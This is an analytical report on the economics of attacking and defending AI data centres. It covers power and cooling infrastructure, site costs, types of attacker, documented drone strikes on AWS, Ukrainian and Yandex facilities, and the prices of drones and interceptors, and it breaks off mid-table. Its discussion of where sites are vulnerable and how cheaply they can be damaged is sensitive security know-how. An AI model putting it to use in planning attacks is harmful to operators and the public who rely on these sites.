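# The economics of attacking and defending AI data centres

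## What is an AI data centre, and who might attack one?

An AI data centre is a building, or a campus of buildings, that houses, powers and cools the chips on which companies train and run AI models such as those behind chatbots. Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a public database of these sites, counts neighbouring buildings (as a rule of thumb, those less than 10 km apart) as one data centre if they share an owner or operator and run hardware specialised for AI. The biggest sites cost tens of billions of dollars, and a few can draw more electricity than the city of San Diego uses on average. In March 2026 Iranian drones damaged three data centres of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing arm, in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. Since then, operators as well as military planners have had to ask what it costs to disable such a site and to prevent such an attack.

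### From the grid to the chip

Electricity normally reaches a site from the transmission grid at high voltage. Transformers at a substation lower the voltage, and equipment inside the buildings lowers it further in stages, to less than one volt at the chip. The current rises as the voltage falls (Song, Kong and colleagues, *From Grid to Chip*, 2026). If the grid fails, batteries take over at once until slower sources, typically diesel generators, are running. *From Grid to Chip* cites an estimate that the batteries are in use for under 0.1 per cent of their working lives. Some operators also generate power from gas on site, either until the grid connection is ready or as the main supply.

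The chips sit in racks, cabinets a little over two metres tall. One standard Nvidia rack holds 72 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing. It draws more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data centre, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Almost all of that power becomes heat, and air cannot carry it away fast enough. So a liquid coolant runs through metal plates on the chips and passes the heat to water, and cooling equipment releases it outdoors. According to *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026), less than half of the electricity in an AI data centre goes to the chips, and cooling uses much of the rest.

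Fibre-optic cables carry training data and users' requests in and the model's answers out. Operators duplicate much of this infrastructure. AWS says its data centres have redundant water, power, telecom and internet connections, according to AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters*.

### Why so much computing sits in one place

Training is the stage at which a model learns patterns from a very large body of data. For a leading model, it takes around 10²⁶ calculations. Ostrovsky illustrates that if everyone on Earth did one calculation per second, they would need about 400 million years. To finish in a reasonable time, companies use hundreds of thousands of chips at once. Thousands of them do the same computation on different pieces of data, then pool the results before the next step, so one slow link delays all the others. This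 makes short, fast connections important, and the easiest way to get them is to pack the chips together.

Costs and permitting both favour building fewer, larger sites. Epoch AI's explainer suggests that one 5-gigawatt site may be cheaper than five 1-gigawatt sites, partly because the builder needs approval in only one place. Each additional site also needs its own grid connection, backup generation and cooling, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (The National, 2026).

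Power may be the tightest constraint. Song and colleagues report that a data centre typically takes 18 to 36 months to build, while the grid work takes 5 to 10 years. A new project takes about ten years from plan to connection in Amsterdam and Tokyo, but two in Mumbai. A company that finds a site with a gigawatt to spare therefore has a strong incentive to use all of it, and few countries have many such sites. In an explainer, Epoch AI expects American AI data centres to need 20 to 30 gigawatts by late 2027. Thirty gigawatts is about 5 per cent of average power generation in the United States but 90 per cent of Britain's.

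Serving users quickly, wherever they are, gives operators little reason to spread AI data centres out, because distance adds little to the wait. A signal takes about 12.5 milliseconds to travel the 2,500 km from Texas to New York, while a model takes about ten seconds to write a thousand words.

All this applies more to training than to inference, which is the running of a finished model. A single reply takes roughly 10¹⁴ calculations, a trillionth of the training total, and an operator can serve replies from many places. Training may also spread across several sites linked by fibre, because one site may not get enough power. Ostrovsky notes that a frontier training run could need 10 gigawatts by the end of the decade, while the largest American power plant generates around 7. For now, the largest single sites are still growing. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity in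 one data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

### Size and price

The November 2026 update of Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle site as the largest in operation, at about 1,037 megawatts, followed by SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 at about 946. These estimates count only the power available to the computing hardware, and Epoch AI expects them to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 per cent of the time. The top two differ by only about a tenth, so their order is uncertain. The largest planned site listed, Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin, would reach about 2,263 megawatts in 2028.

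Epoch AI's *Methodology* uses a flat cost of $38 billion per gigawatt of computing power, made up of $26 billion for servers and networking and $12 billion for land, buildings and utility works. At that rate, New Carlisle would cost about $39 billion.

Stargate UAE, the site that comes up most in discussions of attack, is smaller for now. It is a 1-gigawatt cluster that the Emirati firm G42 is building with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank, as the first phase of a planned 5-gigawatt campus. Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* puts the cluster's cost at $30 billion. The first 200 megawatts are due this year, and in October El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial* described them as almost finished. The difference between $30 billion and $38 billion may depend on whether the gigawatt includes cooling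 and other overheads. If it does, Epoch AI's model also gives about $30 billion.

Khaleej Times' *UAE, Saudi Arabia to add up to 3GW of data centre power* (2026) cites much lower average costs of $11 million per megawatt in the UAE and $13 million in North America, or $11 billion and $13 billion per gigawatt. These figures almost certainly leave out the servers, because they are so close to Epoch AI's figure for construction alone. Whether servers are included affects how large the cost of protection looks. On Epoch AI's split, strengthening the building at an extra 5 per cent of construction cost would add less than 2 per cent to the cost of the whole site, and about two thirds of what it protected would be hardware.

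### Interrupted service, destroyed equipment, lost data

An attack can harm an operator and its customers in three ways. It can interrupt service, at a cost that grows by the hour. It can damage equipment, so that the operator has to pay for new chips and electrical gear and wait for them to arrive. It can also permanently destroy data that isn't copied elsewhere.

Interruption and destruction need not occur together. A power failure can halt a site for a day without damaging anything, and a fire can destroy a hall of servers with little effect on customers because other buildings take over the work. Mike Chapple, who teaches IT at the University of Notre Dame, told AP that Amazon generally arranges its services so that losing one data centre is "relatively unimportant", but that losing several in the same availability zone might leave too little capacity. An availability zone is one or more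 data centres that a cloud provider builds to fail independently of the other zones in the same region, usually within about 100 km. The March strikes caused both interruption and destruction, with AWS reporting structural damage, disrupted power and water damage from firefighting.

The cost of an interruption depends on what the chips were doing. Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* (2026) warns that even the slightest disruption can have long-term consequences for model training. Song and colleagues, however, find that the value of compute load, roughly what an operator would pay for electricity to keep a task running, is less than a tenth as high for interruptible work such as training as for tasks that customers have under a service guarantee. The value is lower because a training run saves its state at intervals, in a checkpoint, and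 can resume from there.

That estimate is for pauses the operator chooses, but an attack comes without warning. The training run loses any progress made since the last checkpoint, and if the chips are destroyed, it can't resume without replacements. Still, the alarm in Bloomberg Government's article seems excessive for a short outage that leaves the hardware and the checkpoint intact.

A trained model is a very large file, so a copy kept at another site survives even if the original is destroyed. Theft does a different kind of harm, because the owner still has the model.

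### Four kinds of attacker

"No one really worried about big boxes sitting in the middle of nowhere," Greg Parker of the consultancy FTI told Bloomberg Government, but people now worry about attacks on data centres. Potential attackers differ in how much they can spend, what they want, and how much they mind being caught.

| Attacker | Budget | Aim | Fear of being caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| State at war | Military; enough to strike repeatedly | Weaken an enemy's forces or economy, put pressure on its partners | Low; it may announce the attack, though it may fear retaliation |
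| State acting covertly | Large, but secrecy limits what it can use | Sabotage or theft short of open conflict | High; exposure could bring reprisals |
| Violent extremist group | Small | Disruption and publicity for a cause | Mixed; it wants credit for the act but no arrests |
| Vandal or thief | Very small | Private gain, a grudge, or damage for its own sake | Usually high |

Iran is the clear case of a state at war. Its state media called the March strikes blows to "the enemy's technological infrastructure", according to the World Economic Forum (2026), and in April its armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a potential target. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) gives a reason to expect more such attacks. Each side in the cold war kept lists of the other's airfields, silos and supporting facilities, and the paper argues that data centres plausibly belong on the same kind of list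 once they train and run military systems. It adds that an enemy might also hit them to hurt an industry, because AI serves both civilian and military purposes. A private company can do little by itself against such an attacker. Brian Levine, a former US cybercrime prosecutor, told Bloomberg Government that there is "a minimal number of things" a data centre can do about a bomb from an F-16.

Evidence on covert attacks is thinner. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, judges that AI data centres are likely to tempt China and Russia to steal from them or sabotage them, but this is an assessment of motive and isn't based on an actual incident. A German case from 2026 shows how hard it can be to tell who was responsible even after an attack. When someone attacked the country's electricity network, suspicion first fell on Russia. In September police arrested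 a 48-year-old man who had apparently written letters claiming the attacks as a protest against fossil fuels. Hans-Jakob Schindler of the Counter Extremism Project, in The World's *German police arrest suspect in case of apparent climate extremism* (2026), counted three successful attacks and at least 21 more in preparation. So far the man seems to have acted alone. If so, one person was able to carry out a campaign that looked like the work of a state, and this kind of confusion also helps states that want to hide their involvement.

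Extremists have considered attacking data centres for some years. In 2021 an American court sentenced a Texas man to ten years in prison for plotting to blow one up. He had tried to get explosives from an undercover FBI employee, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Texas Man Sentenced to 10 Years for Plotting to Attack Data Centers*. A police intelligence report obtained by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) predicts that violent extremists will "escalate their targeting of AI data centers", though it identified no plans against particular facilities near Philadelphia.

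The lowest level of attacker is hard to tell apart from the one above it. Prosecutors in Arizona accuse a 23-year-old of setting off an explosive device in June 2026 at a substation that serves data centres. KJZZ's *AZ man faces 5 felony charges* (2026) reports $150,000 in damage and mentions no motive. The accused burned himself and called 911. Guards, fences, cameras and alarms are meant to protect against attacks like this, but AP notes that operators did not design them with missiles in mind.

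Any of the four might also work through an insider, someone with authorised access to the site. American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) lists espionage and sabotage among the things an insider could do. The same report cites a survey in which 61 per cent of professionals named physical security as a leading threat to American data centres, up from 40 per cent in 2024. The survey measures professionals' concern, so it does not show how often attacks happen.

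### Two classes of drone

The word "drone" covers two very different weapons. A one-way attack drone is an uncrewed aircraft that carries a warhead and destroys itself on impact. Long-range models can be launched from another country, hundreds of kilometres away, and are in practice weapons of states and the armed groups they supply. A private person can buy a small commercial drone, but it carries a light load, and its pilot is usually near the target, where police may find them.

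The damage a long-range weapon does to a concrete building is very little guide to what a hobby drone could do, and a fall in the price of hobby drones does not make a long-range strike any cheaper. The defenders also differ, since an air force deals with long-range strikes while site security and the police deal with hobby drones. Warnings often fail to separate the two. *Data Center Physical Security* (2026), by Flashpoint, which sells threat intelligence, describes an "unprecedented airborne threat vector" from cheap drones that a pilot steers through an onboard camera. It bases the warning on growing public hostility to data centres and on how easy the drones are to get. Both are reasons to expect attempts, but they don't show how much harm an attempt would do. The March strikes don't show this either, because Iran used long-range weapons.

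Either kind of drone costs very little compared with a site worth $30 billion or more. An owner cannot set a budget for protection from that ratio, because an attack may not destroy the whole site and most sites have never been attacked. The owner can instead compare the yearly cost of a protection with how much it reduces the expected annual loss, which is the probability of a successful attack in a year multiplied by the loss it would cause. Cheap weapons raise that probability. They also let an attacker try again after a failure or move on to an unprotected site. How cheap must an attack be before defence is no longer worth its cost?

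## What have drone strikes done to data centres so far?

The economics of attacking and defending data centres depend partly on how much harm a drone does once it gets through. In March 2026 Iran struck AWS sites in the Gulf, and that autumn Russia and Ukraine attacked each other's data centres. Most affected customers of AWS and of Yandex, the Russian technology company that suffered most, could carry on from other sites. But repairs take months, and some customers have permanently lost data.

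### AWS in the Gulf

The United States and Israel launched air strikes on Iran on 28 February. Early the next morning, drones damaged AWS data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. AWS first reported only that unidentified objects had struck one of its UAE data centres and started a fire, according to Business Standard's *Amazon Web Services' data centres in UAE, Bahrain damaged by drone strikes*. AWS later confirmed that drones had directly struck two data centres in the UAE and that a nearby strike had damaged one in Bahrain.

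The two UAE facilities were in different availability zones, and the region has only three. The third zone kept running, though the damage elsewhere affected some of its services. AWS adapted its software while it repaired the buildings, so that some functions could return before the repairs were finished. It prioritised storage and a database service because many other services depend on them. But it warned that some services would have to wait for the physical repairs. It told customers to back up their data immediately and consider moving to another region.

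*Drone strikes damage Amazon data centres in UAE and Bahrain, disrupting services* (The National, 2026) reported on 3 March that Amazon expected to need "at least a day" to restore power and connectivity in full, but there was no firm date for Bahrain. *Drones attack several AWS Middle East region data centers amid Iran war* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reported that AWS was still waiting for permission to restore power safely, so part of the early downtime came from safety precautions.

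Several large UAE banks had trouble with their apps and phone banking at about the same time. The National reported that it was unclear whether the damage at AWS was the cause, so these outages are poor evidence of the wider economic cost.

Recovery has taken far longer than the estimate of "at least a day". In April a second zone in Bahrain failed, and the whole region went offline. On 15 September, six and a half months after the first strikes, AWS said in two updates that it could not restore anything "hosted exclusively" in the Bahrain region or in one of the three UAE zones (Markovic, 2026, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*). It was still working on the other two UAE zones and expected to report on the return of services there "in the coming months". It promised a further update on Bahrain in early 2027.

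The word "exclusively" means that customers who kept a copy elsewhere still have their data, and AWS said that most customers in both countries had already moved their work by then. The updates that Markovic quotes don't give the amount of data lost. Drones struck two UAE zones directly, but AWS has written off the data in only one zone, so the data in at least one of the two may still be recoverable.

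The evidence that cheap drones caused the data loss is clearer for the UAE than for Bahrain. AWS attributed the direct hits in the UAE to drones, and Markovic mentions no later damage there. Cheap drones, together with the water that firefighters used, therefore seem to have been enough to put one zone's data beyond recovery. In Bahrain, the March drone damaged one zone, but the region stayed partly online until a second zone failed. Markovic doesn't name the weapon behind that failure. If it was a cruise missile, for example, a weapon much more expensive than a drone did part of the damage. Bahrain is therefore weak evidence that one or two drones can destroy a whole region's data.

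Iran's intent is also uncertain. Tom's Hardware could not say whether Iran had deliberately targeted AWS. Iranian state media claimed the strikes as blows to enemy technology, but a government at war has reason to claim an accidental hit as well as a planned one. The drone that came down near the Bahrain site may have had another target. Whether the strikes were deliberate affects estimates of how often such attacks will happen, but the damage is the same either way.

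### Russia's strikes on Ukrainian data centres

In September 2026 Russia began to hit data centres in Kyiv almost daily. NV's *Russia intensifies strikes on Ukraine’s digital infrastructure* (2026) reports that the Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, dates the increase to the middle of the month and attributes it to a search for "alternative defeat mechanisms" after battlefield setbacks. A Czech report, Lupa.cz's *Ruský Yandex hlásí po útoku ukrajinských dronů na jeho datacentrum výpadky služeb*, dates systematic Russian attacks to the autumn of 2025. Both could be right, since the institute describes an increase and some strikes may have come earlier. The incidents with named companies and known damage date from September 2026 onwards.

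The Kyiv Independent's *Russian strikes on Kyiv data centers disrupt operations* reports attacks on four consecutive days. On 23 September, an attack damaged a data centre that housed equipment of the internet provider UTELS, disrupting internet access for around 100,000 households in and around Kyiv. The next day, Russia destroyed the data centre that hosted MiroHost's servers, and the company could not say when its services would return. On 25 September, strikes damaged data centres of the telecoms companies Datagroup and Cosmonova. Cosmonova was hit again the following day and went offline.

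Some of these data centres occupied part of an ordinary office building. A drone hit one such building on 25 September, killing four people and injuring seven, according to Antena 3's *Rusia a început să atace centrele de date și furnizorii de internet* (2026), a Romanian report that draws on the BBC. It adds that the damage in Kyiv stopped the electronic boards at bus stops in Lutsk, in the far north-west of Ukraine.

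Meduza's *Russia keeps attacking Ukrainian data centers, calling it a ‘mandatory digital detox’* (2026) reported that Cosmonova's shutdown interrupted the broadcasts of several television channels, while Datagroup said that all its services continued to run from backup sites. The two companies were attacked in the same city in the same week. Backup sites are the obvious explanation for the different outcomes, but Cosmonova was hit twice, and the physical damage may not have been equal.

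Anatolii Frolenkov, who represents an internet exchange point (a place where providers connect their networks), told The Kyiv Independent that providers can limit the effect of a strike by duplicating equipment elsewhere, including abroad, though many cannot afford to. He still expected outages of a couple of hours rather than a national blackout, and an adviser to President Zelensky made a similar point about how decentralised Ukraine's internet is.

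Russia's defence ministry described the sites as military targets. In late September it said that Russian Geran one-way attack drones had hit data centres of Omega Telecom and Kyivstar and forced Ukrainian soldiers into a "digital detox", according to Xinhua's *Russian Defense Ministry says strikes hit data centers serving Ukrainian military* (2026). Ukraine's foreign minister had already said on 23 September that data centres are civilian infrastructure that people rely on for air-raid warnings, not military targets, as Antena 3 reported. The Russian ministry's statements are good evidence that Russia meant to hit these sites, but much weaker evidence of who used them or how badly the drones damaged them.

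The same caution applies to the longer list in CNews' *Поражен крупный центр обработки данных ВСУ* (2026), a Russian report that relies on the ministry. The list includes a bank's data centre in Kyiv in early October and, most recently, a data centre in Dnipro on the night of 2 December. The ministry said drones hit the Dnipro site and that Ukraine's army used it to process satellite images. No one had disclosed the extent of the damage when CNews published.

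Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's Yandex data centers housing two top supercomputers* gives a better idea of the scale. It reports that attacks damaged or destroyed data centres belonging to at least eight Ukrainian companies between 23 September and early October. The article also mentions Russian missiles, so drones may not have caused all the damage.

### Three Yandex sites in four nights

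The strikes on Russia came in October and targeted Yandex, Russia's largest technology company and the developer of YandexGPT, one of the country's two leading AI models. Zelensky did not explicitly claim the first strike, but he said, "We always respond in mirror-like fashion," according to The Free Press Journal's *Russian AI Giant Yandex Hit By Second Drone Strike In Two Days*, citing Reuters.

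On the night of 8 October, a fire broke out at the Yandex data centre in Sasovo, south-east of Moscow. Yandex Cloud, which rents out computing, at first reported only a power supply incident in one availability zone, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Russia's largest Yandex data center reportedly hit in drone attack*. It later said on its status page that a drone attack had caused the fire and that the entire site had stopped, as Lupa.cz reported. Satellite images show damage and signs of fire, according to UA.News' *Ukrainian drones attacked Yandex's second data center within 24 hours*. The owner's admission and the independent images make Sasovo one of the best-documented cases. Even here, it is unclear whether the data centre was the intended target, because it shares its grounds with a machine-tool plant that is under British sanctions for its role in Russia's defence industry.

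Yandex said its main consumer services kept running, although users reported problems with its mail and payment services. Its cloud customers were hit harder. The websites of Russian Railways, a property portal and the football club Spartak Moscow had problems, and a monitoring service logged 58,268 complaints in a day.

The following night drones hit Kaluga, south-west of Moscow, and completely disabled several modules of a much larger Yandex site. According to Fakti.bg's *Yandex data center in Kaluga hit by drone strike*, the regional governor said that air defences had shot down 26 drones over three districts and the city of Kaluga, and that nine people had been injured. None of the injured was at the data centre. On the night of 11 October a third Yandex site, in Vladimir, stopped completely after another attack.

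News reports have described both Sasovo and Kaluga as Yandex's largest data centre. Kaluga is clearly larger by electrical capacity, at 63 megawatts against about 12 for Sasovo. The Kyiv Independent took its description of Sasovo from Yandex, and that description probably predates Kaluga. Kaluga opened only in the second half of 2023, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones strike largest data center in Russia*.

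By 30 October, less than three weeks after the last strike, all of Yandex's services were available again with their key functions, though engineers were still restoring other functions, according to *После атак на дата-центры «Яндекс» восстановил все сервисы* (2026). But rebuilding the sites and buying new equipment could take up to six months if no further attacks follow, according to Mediasat's *Ukrainian drones strike a Russian bank’s data center for the first time* (2026).

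Yandex's recovery looks much faster than AWS's partly because the two companies measured different things. Yandex counts a service as restored when its main functions work, whichever site they run from, while the AWS updates cover the damaged regions themselves. AWS also had less need to hurry its repairs, because customers could move to its other regions and it might lose the repaired buildings again.

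On 10 November Yandex said it had restored access to 97.16 per cent of its cloud customers' data and that the other 2.84 per cent was permanently lost. AWS's September updates gave no precise figure for lost data. Татар-информ's *«Яндекс» не может восстановить почти 3% данных клиентов Cloud после атак БПЛА* quotes two causes, critical damage to equipment and the lack of a backup on the platform. Customers who had used Yandex's backup tools lost nothing. Before the strikes, customers had to switch backups on themselves, but Yandex has since made them automatic for new virtual machines. An inexpensive change of settings would apparently have prevented the permanent loss, despite the bad damage to the buildings.

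Customers may also have to bear more of the cost of future strikes. Immediately after the second strike, Yandex added a clause to its user agreement excluding liability for outages caused by drones and other acts of war, according to 1news.az's *«Яндекс» потерял часть данных клиентов Cloud после ударов*.

### How much did Yandex lose?

Outside estimates are higher than the company's own, and some are probably too high. The newspaper Kommersant put the lost capacity at about 115 megawatts, according to *Атаки дронов на дата-центры России усугубили дефицит мощностей* (2026). That is the combined capacity of the three sites that drones hit (12, 63 and 40 megawatts). But Kaluga lost only some of its modules, so the capacity that failed must be smaller.

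The Moscow Times' *Russia’s AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026) puts the facilities hit in October at roughly 11 per cent of Russia's data centre capacity. This figure also counts the sites' full capacity, regardless of how much of it failed. If it refers to the same 115 megawatts, Russia has a little over 1,000 megawatts in total, about as much as Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle site alone.

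Early reports and later evidence differ most on AI. Yandex trained its models on three supercomputers, two at Sasovo and one at Vladimir, all built around Nvidia A100 chips. A source told Kommersant that they made up 73 per cent of Russia's supercomputing capacity. Tom's Hardware judged from the size of the Sasovo fire that their chances of survival were low. Fortune went further on 22 October with the headline *'This effectively sets Russia far behind in the AI race'* (2026).

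Yandex has since said that the supercomputers at two of the sites were not damaged and that it has moved them elsewhere, according to 24 часа's *Яндекс" загубила безвъзвратно 3% от облачните си данни след атаките*, which relays Reuters. That would be all three of its supercomputers, two at Sasovo and one at Vladimir. The company has an interest in reassuring investors, and nobody seems to have checked its statement independently, but the statement is more direct evidence than a guess from the size of a fire. If it is true, the strikes disrupted Yandex's AI work for some months at most.

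Kommersant's sources expected new power and cooling equipment to take two to six months, a new building about a year and a half, and new supercomputers up to two years because of sanctions. They thought restoring the computing infrastructure might cost hundreds of billions of roubles (billions of dollars). If the supercomputers survived, there is no need to wait for new ones, and repairs should cost much less.

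The estimate for the power and cooling equipment of a site like Vladimir, excluding servers, is 20 to 35 billion roubles, or roughly $240 million to $420 million at the October exchange rate. That is $6 million to $10.5 million per megawatt. The Russian figure seems plausible, because Epoch AI's cost model includes $12 million per megawatt for land, buildings and utility works in an AI data centre.

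The trade publication ComNews estimated that a day of complete downtime would cost Yandex about 4 billion roubles (around $48 million). Yandex never went down completely, so multiplying this figure by the number of days until recovery would greatly exaggerate the loss.

Yandex also had to find replacement capacity when little was available. Before the strikes, Russia had 150 to 200 megawatts of unmet demand for data centres. According to TechRadar's *Ukrainian drone strikes hit Russian data centers across six regions* (2026), customers were using nearly 90 per cent of cloud resources nationwide and Moscow had only about 50 megawatts to spare. Yandex arranged for three other cloud companies to take in its customers quickly, and some Russian businesses began looking for space in Kazakhstan and Belarus. President Putin then ordered private data centres to reserve 10 per cent of their capacity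 for Russian online services. A country with more idle servers would have absorbed the same loss more easily.

### Sberbank, VK and the tax service

On 14 October drones attacked a data centre that Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, is building in Balakovo, on the Volga. A deputy head of the bank confirmed the attack and said all services were running normally. Photographs suggest damage to the building, and the news outlet Astra confirmed the hit using open sources, according to The Insider's *Ukrainian drones attack Russia’s largest Sberbank data center* (2026). One person died in the city that morning.

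Sberbank does not expect to finish the site until 2027, and an unfinished data centre has few services to lose. Its calm compared with the chaos at Yandex therefore does not show that the bank protects its sites better, although CNA's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data centre in attack on AI ambitions* reported that commentators drew that conclusion. The Kyiv Independent's *Ukrainian drones reportedly hit Sberbank data center in Russia* reported that users had complained of trouble with the bank's online services and its GigaChat model that day, but this contradicts the bank's account, and the cause could have been elsewhere.

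The project costs 30 billion roubles, or about $360 million. It is supposed to house a supercomputer worth 500 billion roubles, more than sixteen times as much. An attack before the chips arrive can delay a data centre but puts only a small part of its eventual value at risk.

There is less evidence after Balakovo. On 23 October drones targeted a data centre in Gorodets, in the Nizhny Novgorod region, that stores tax records and other state registers, according to Zoria (2026), in *Russia’s tax service runs on two key data centers*. Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drone attacks hammer Russia's finance ministry data center* describes the facility as damaged. It is unclear how bad the damage was or whether any records were lost.

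There is even less evidence for VK, which runs Russia's largest social network. LB.ua's *Удари по російських дата-центрах* (2026), a Ukrainian account, counts six strikes on the twelve large data centres of Yandex, VK and Sberbank. But it names only five regions, and the companies admitted hits in four, so four of twelve is the safer count. In the fifth region, Leningrad, the account records disruption to VK's services. The sixth strike may be the one on the tax service, whose site belongs to none of the three companies.

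LB.ua also argues that Ukraine's strikes achieved more than Russia's because Russian digital services are more centralised. This fits the pattern so far, since strikes on three Yandex sites disrupted services across Russia and taxi bookings abroad, while Kyiv's many small providers failed one at a time. Its claim that the strikes silenced Russian propaganda bots is harder to believe. 24 часа cites an analysis by Cloudflare, an American internet company, which found that nearly all the traffic missing from Yandex's search network came from robots that index web pages. Cloudflare cautioned that a fall in traffic does not necessarily mean that malicious operations have ended.

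Owners' admissions of fires or permanent data loss are the strongest evidence available, because they go against the owners' interests. Their reassurances deserve less trust. The incident grades in the table reflect this.

| Date (2026) | Site | Weapon | Damage | Downtime | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | AWS, UAE (two of three zones) | Drones, direct hits | Structure, power, water; data in one zone lost | Restoration unfinished in September | Strong: company statements |
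| 1 March, then April | AWS, Bahrain | Drone nearby in March; April weapon unclear | Physical damage; data held only in the region lost | Whole region offline from April; next update due in early 2027 | Strong on the loss, weak on its cause in April |
| 23–26 September | Several companies, Kyiv | Drones, perhaps also missiles | From limited damage to a destroyed data centre | None at Datagroup; open-ended at MiroHost | Good on damage: companies and officials. Weak on military use: Russian claims |
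| 8 October | Yandex, Sasovo (about 12 MW) | Drone | Fire | Whole site stopped; services back by 30 October | Strong: company admission, satellite images |
| 9 October | Yandex, Kaluga (63 MW) | Drones | Several modules disabled | Partial; services back by 30 October | Strong: company admission |
| 11 October | Yandex, Vladimir (about 40 MW) | Drones | Critical equipment damage across the Yandex sites; share unclear | Whole site stopped; services back by 30 October | Strong on the shutdown, weaker on the extent |
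| 14 October | Sberbank, Balakovo (unfinished) | Drones | Apparent damage to the building | None, according to the bank | Good on the hit, weak on the damage |
| October | VK, Leningrad region | Reportedly drones | Unknown | Some disruption to services | Weak: no company admission |
| 23 October | Tax service, Gorodets | Drones | Reported damage, extent unclear | Unknown | Weak: press reports |
| 2 December | Data centre, Dnipro | Drones | Undisclosed | Unknown | Weak: Russian claim |

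### A sample from open war

Every attacker in the table was a state at war, able to send drones night after night and with little reason to hide. Drones hit three of Yandex's five large data centres within four nights, but that rate comes from a military campaign and can't be used as the yearly probability of an attack on a site in Virginia or Sweden. The cases do help estimate the harm if a long-range drone reaches such a site, which is the other factor in its expected annual loss.

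Even that half is uncertain, because failed attacks rarely become public. Customers notice when a drone reaches a data centre, and the owner usually has to explain, but if air defences shoot the drone down on the way, only the force that launched it knows where it was heading. All of the 26 drones the governor reported over the Kaluga region may have been flying towards Yandex, or none of them. Dividing the damage by only the drones that arrived therefore makes the attack look cheaper than it was.

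There is also a bias in the other direction, because governments at war and companies with nervous customers have reason to keep quiet about damage that causes no visible outage. Balakovo could be an example.

Most of the sites were also general cloud facilities or ordinary telecoms data centres, and they were small by AI standards. Kaluga has about a sixteenth of New Carlisle's capacity. The cases therefore offer little direct evidence about a campus full of liquid-cooled AI chips, where the hardware is worth far more per square metre and a fire might cost more. If Yandex's account of its supercomputers is right, the strikes on its sites did not destroy any of the machines it uses to train its models.

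Size may also help a defender. Kaluga was the largest of the three Yandex sites and the only one that kept part of its capacity, perhaps because its equipment sits in separate modules. But this could easily have been luck, since there are only three sites and no count of the drones that hit each one.

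## What do attack drones cost, and what does stopping them cost?

A Shahed-136, the Iranian one-way attack drone that Russia also builds, costs somewhere between a few thousand dollars and $80,000. A Patriot missile, which can shoot it down, costs almost $4 million. Analysts measure this gap with the cost-exchange ratio, which divides what the defender spends to stop a weapon by what the attacker spent on it. If the drone costs $35,000, the ratio is about 110 for a Patriot but less than 0.1 for the small interceptor drones that Ukraine uses, so the ratio depends heavily on which weapons the defender has available.

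### The price of a Shahed

The Shahed-136, a simple drone, can carry a 40-kilogram warhead 2,000 km and has an engine similar to a small motorcycle's, according to Phenomenal World's *Drones Like Bicycles* (2026). Estimates of its price vary widely, and most are for the Russian version. *Calculating the Cost-Effectiveness of Russia's Drone Strikes*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, lists $20,000 to $30,000 from an Israeli missile expert, $50,000 from Forbes Ukraine, and about $80,000 from a British analyst who had inspected the parts of a captured drone. CSIS used $35,000 in its own calculations.

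All of those estimates date from early in the war in Ukraine, before Russia had built up its own production. The Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance (2026) gives a Russian price of roughly $200,000 per drone in 2022 and about $70,000 by 2025. The 2025 price is still twice the CSIS figure. Part of the gap may be the difference between what Russia paid Iran and what a drone costs to build.

Iran probably pays much less. Phenomenal World points out that LUCAS, the American copy of the Shahed, costs $35,000 to produce, and that a simpler drone built with Iranian labour is unlikely to cost as much. A contact in Tehran suggested $4,000, which nobody has verified. The article also compares two similar tractors, one American and one Iranian, and finds that the American one costs about five times as much to make. The same ratio would put an Iranian Shahed at $7,000. A tractor is only a rough guide to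 the cost of a drone with a satellite receiver and an autopilot, and the weak rial distorts any price in dollars. But the basic argument is convincing, and the drones Iran sent to the Gulf may have been several times cheaper than press reports assumed.

The calculations below use $35,000. Russia now also sends many jet-powered Shaheds, which are faster and presumably cost more.

### What one shot costs

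The most expensive weapon that defenders regularly use against such attacks is the Patriot system's PAC-3 MSE missile, which costs $3.9 million according to Small Wars Journal. It is mainly meant to stop ballistic missiles, and crews usually fire it at drones only when they have run out of better options. Fighter aircraft can use an AMRAAM missile for about $1 million or an AIM-9 for about $500,000, according to the head of the US Air Force, quoted in Inside Unmanned Systems' *Counter-UAS*. CSIS puts a ground-launched version of the AIM-9 at slightly over $1 million.

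Cheaper weapons have spread quickly. An ordinary rocket fitted with the APKWS laser-guidance kit costs about $35,000, close to the cost of a Shahed. The US Army's Coyote, a small ground-launched interceptor, cost $100,000 a shot in 2024, according to the Hoover Institution. Ukraine's interceptor drones cost up to $3,000 on average, an adviser to its defence ministry said in Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian P1-Sun drones intercept more than 3,000 Shahed-type drones* (2026). UNITED24 Media reports a price of roughly $2,300 from one manufacturer, and The Independent mentions models for as little as $1,000. In February 2026, these drones made 70 per cent of all Shahed interceptions in the Kyiv region, according to Just Security.

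Guns, jammers and lasers cost still less to use. AeroVironment, an American manufacturer, claims its newest laser costs less than $5 a shot, though that can't include the price of the laser itself. An earlier American laser reportedly gave unsatisfactory results when the Army tried it in the Middle East. Microwave weapons, which disable a drone's electronics, can stop many drones at once without using up interceptors. One defeated 49 drones in a single engagement in August 2025, but the Army is still evaluating it.

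| Defence | Price per shot | Ratio against a $35,000 drone | What it can stop | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
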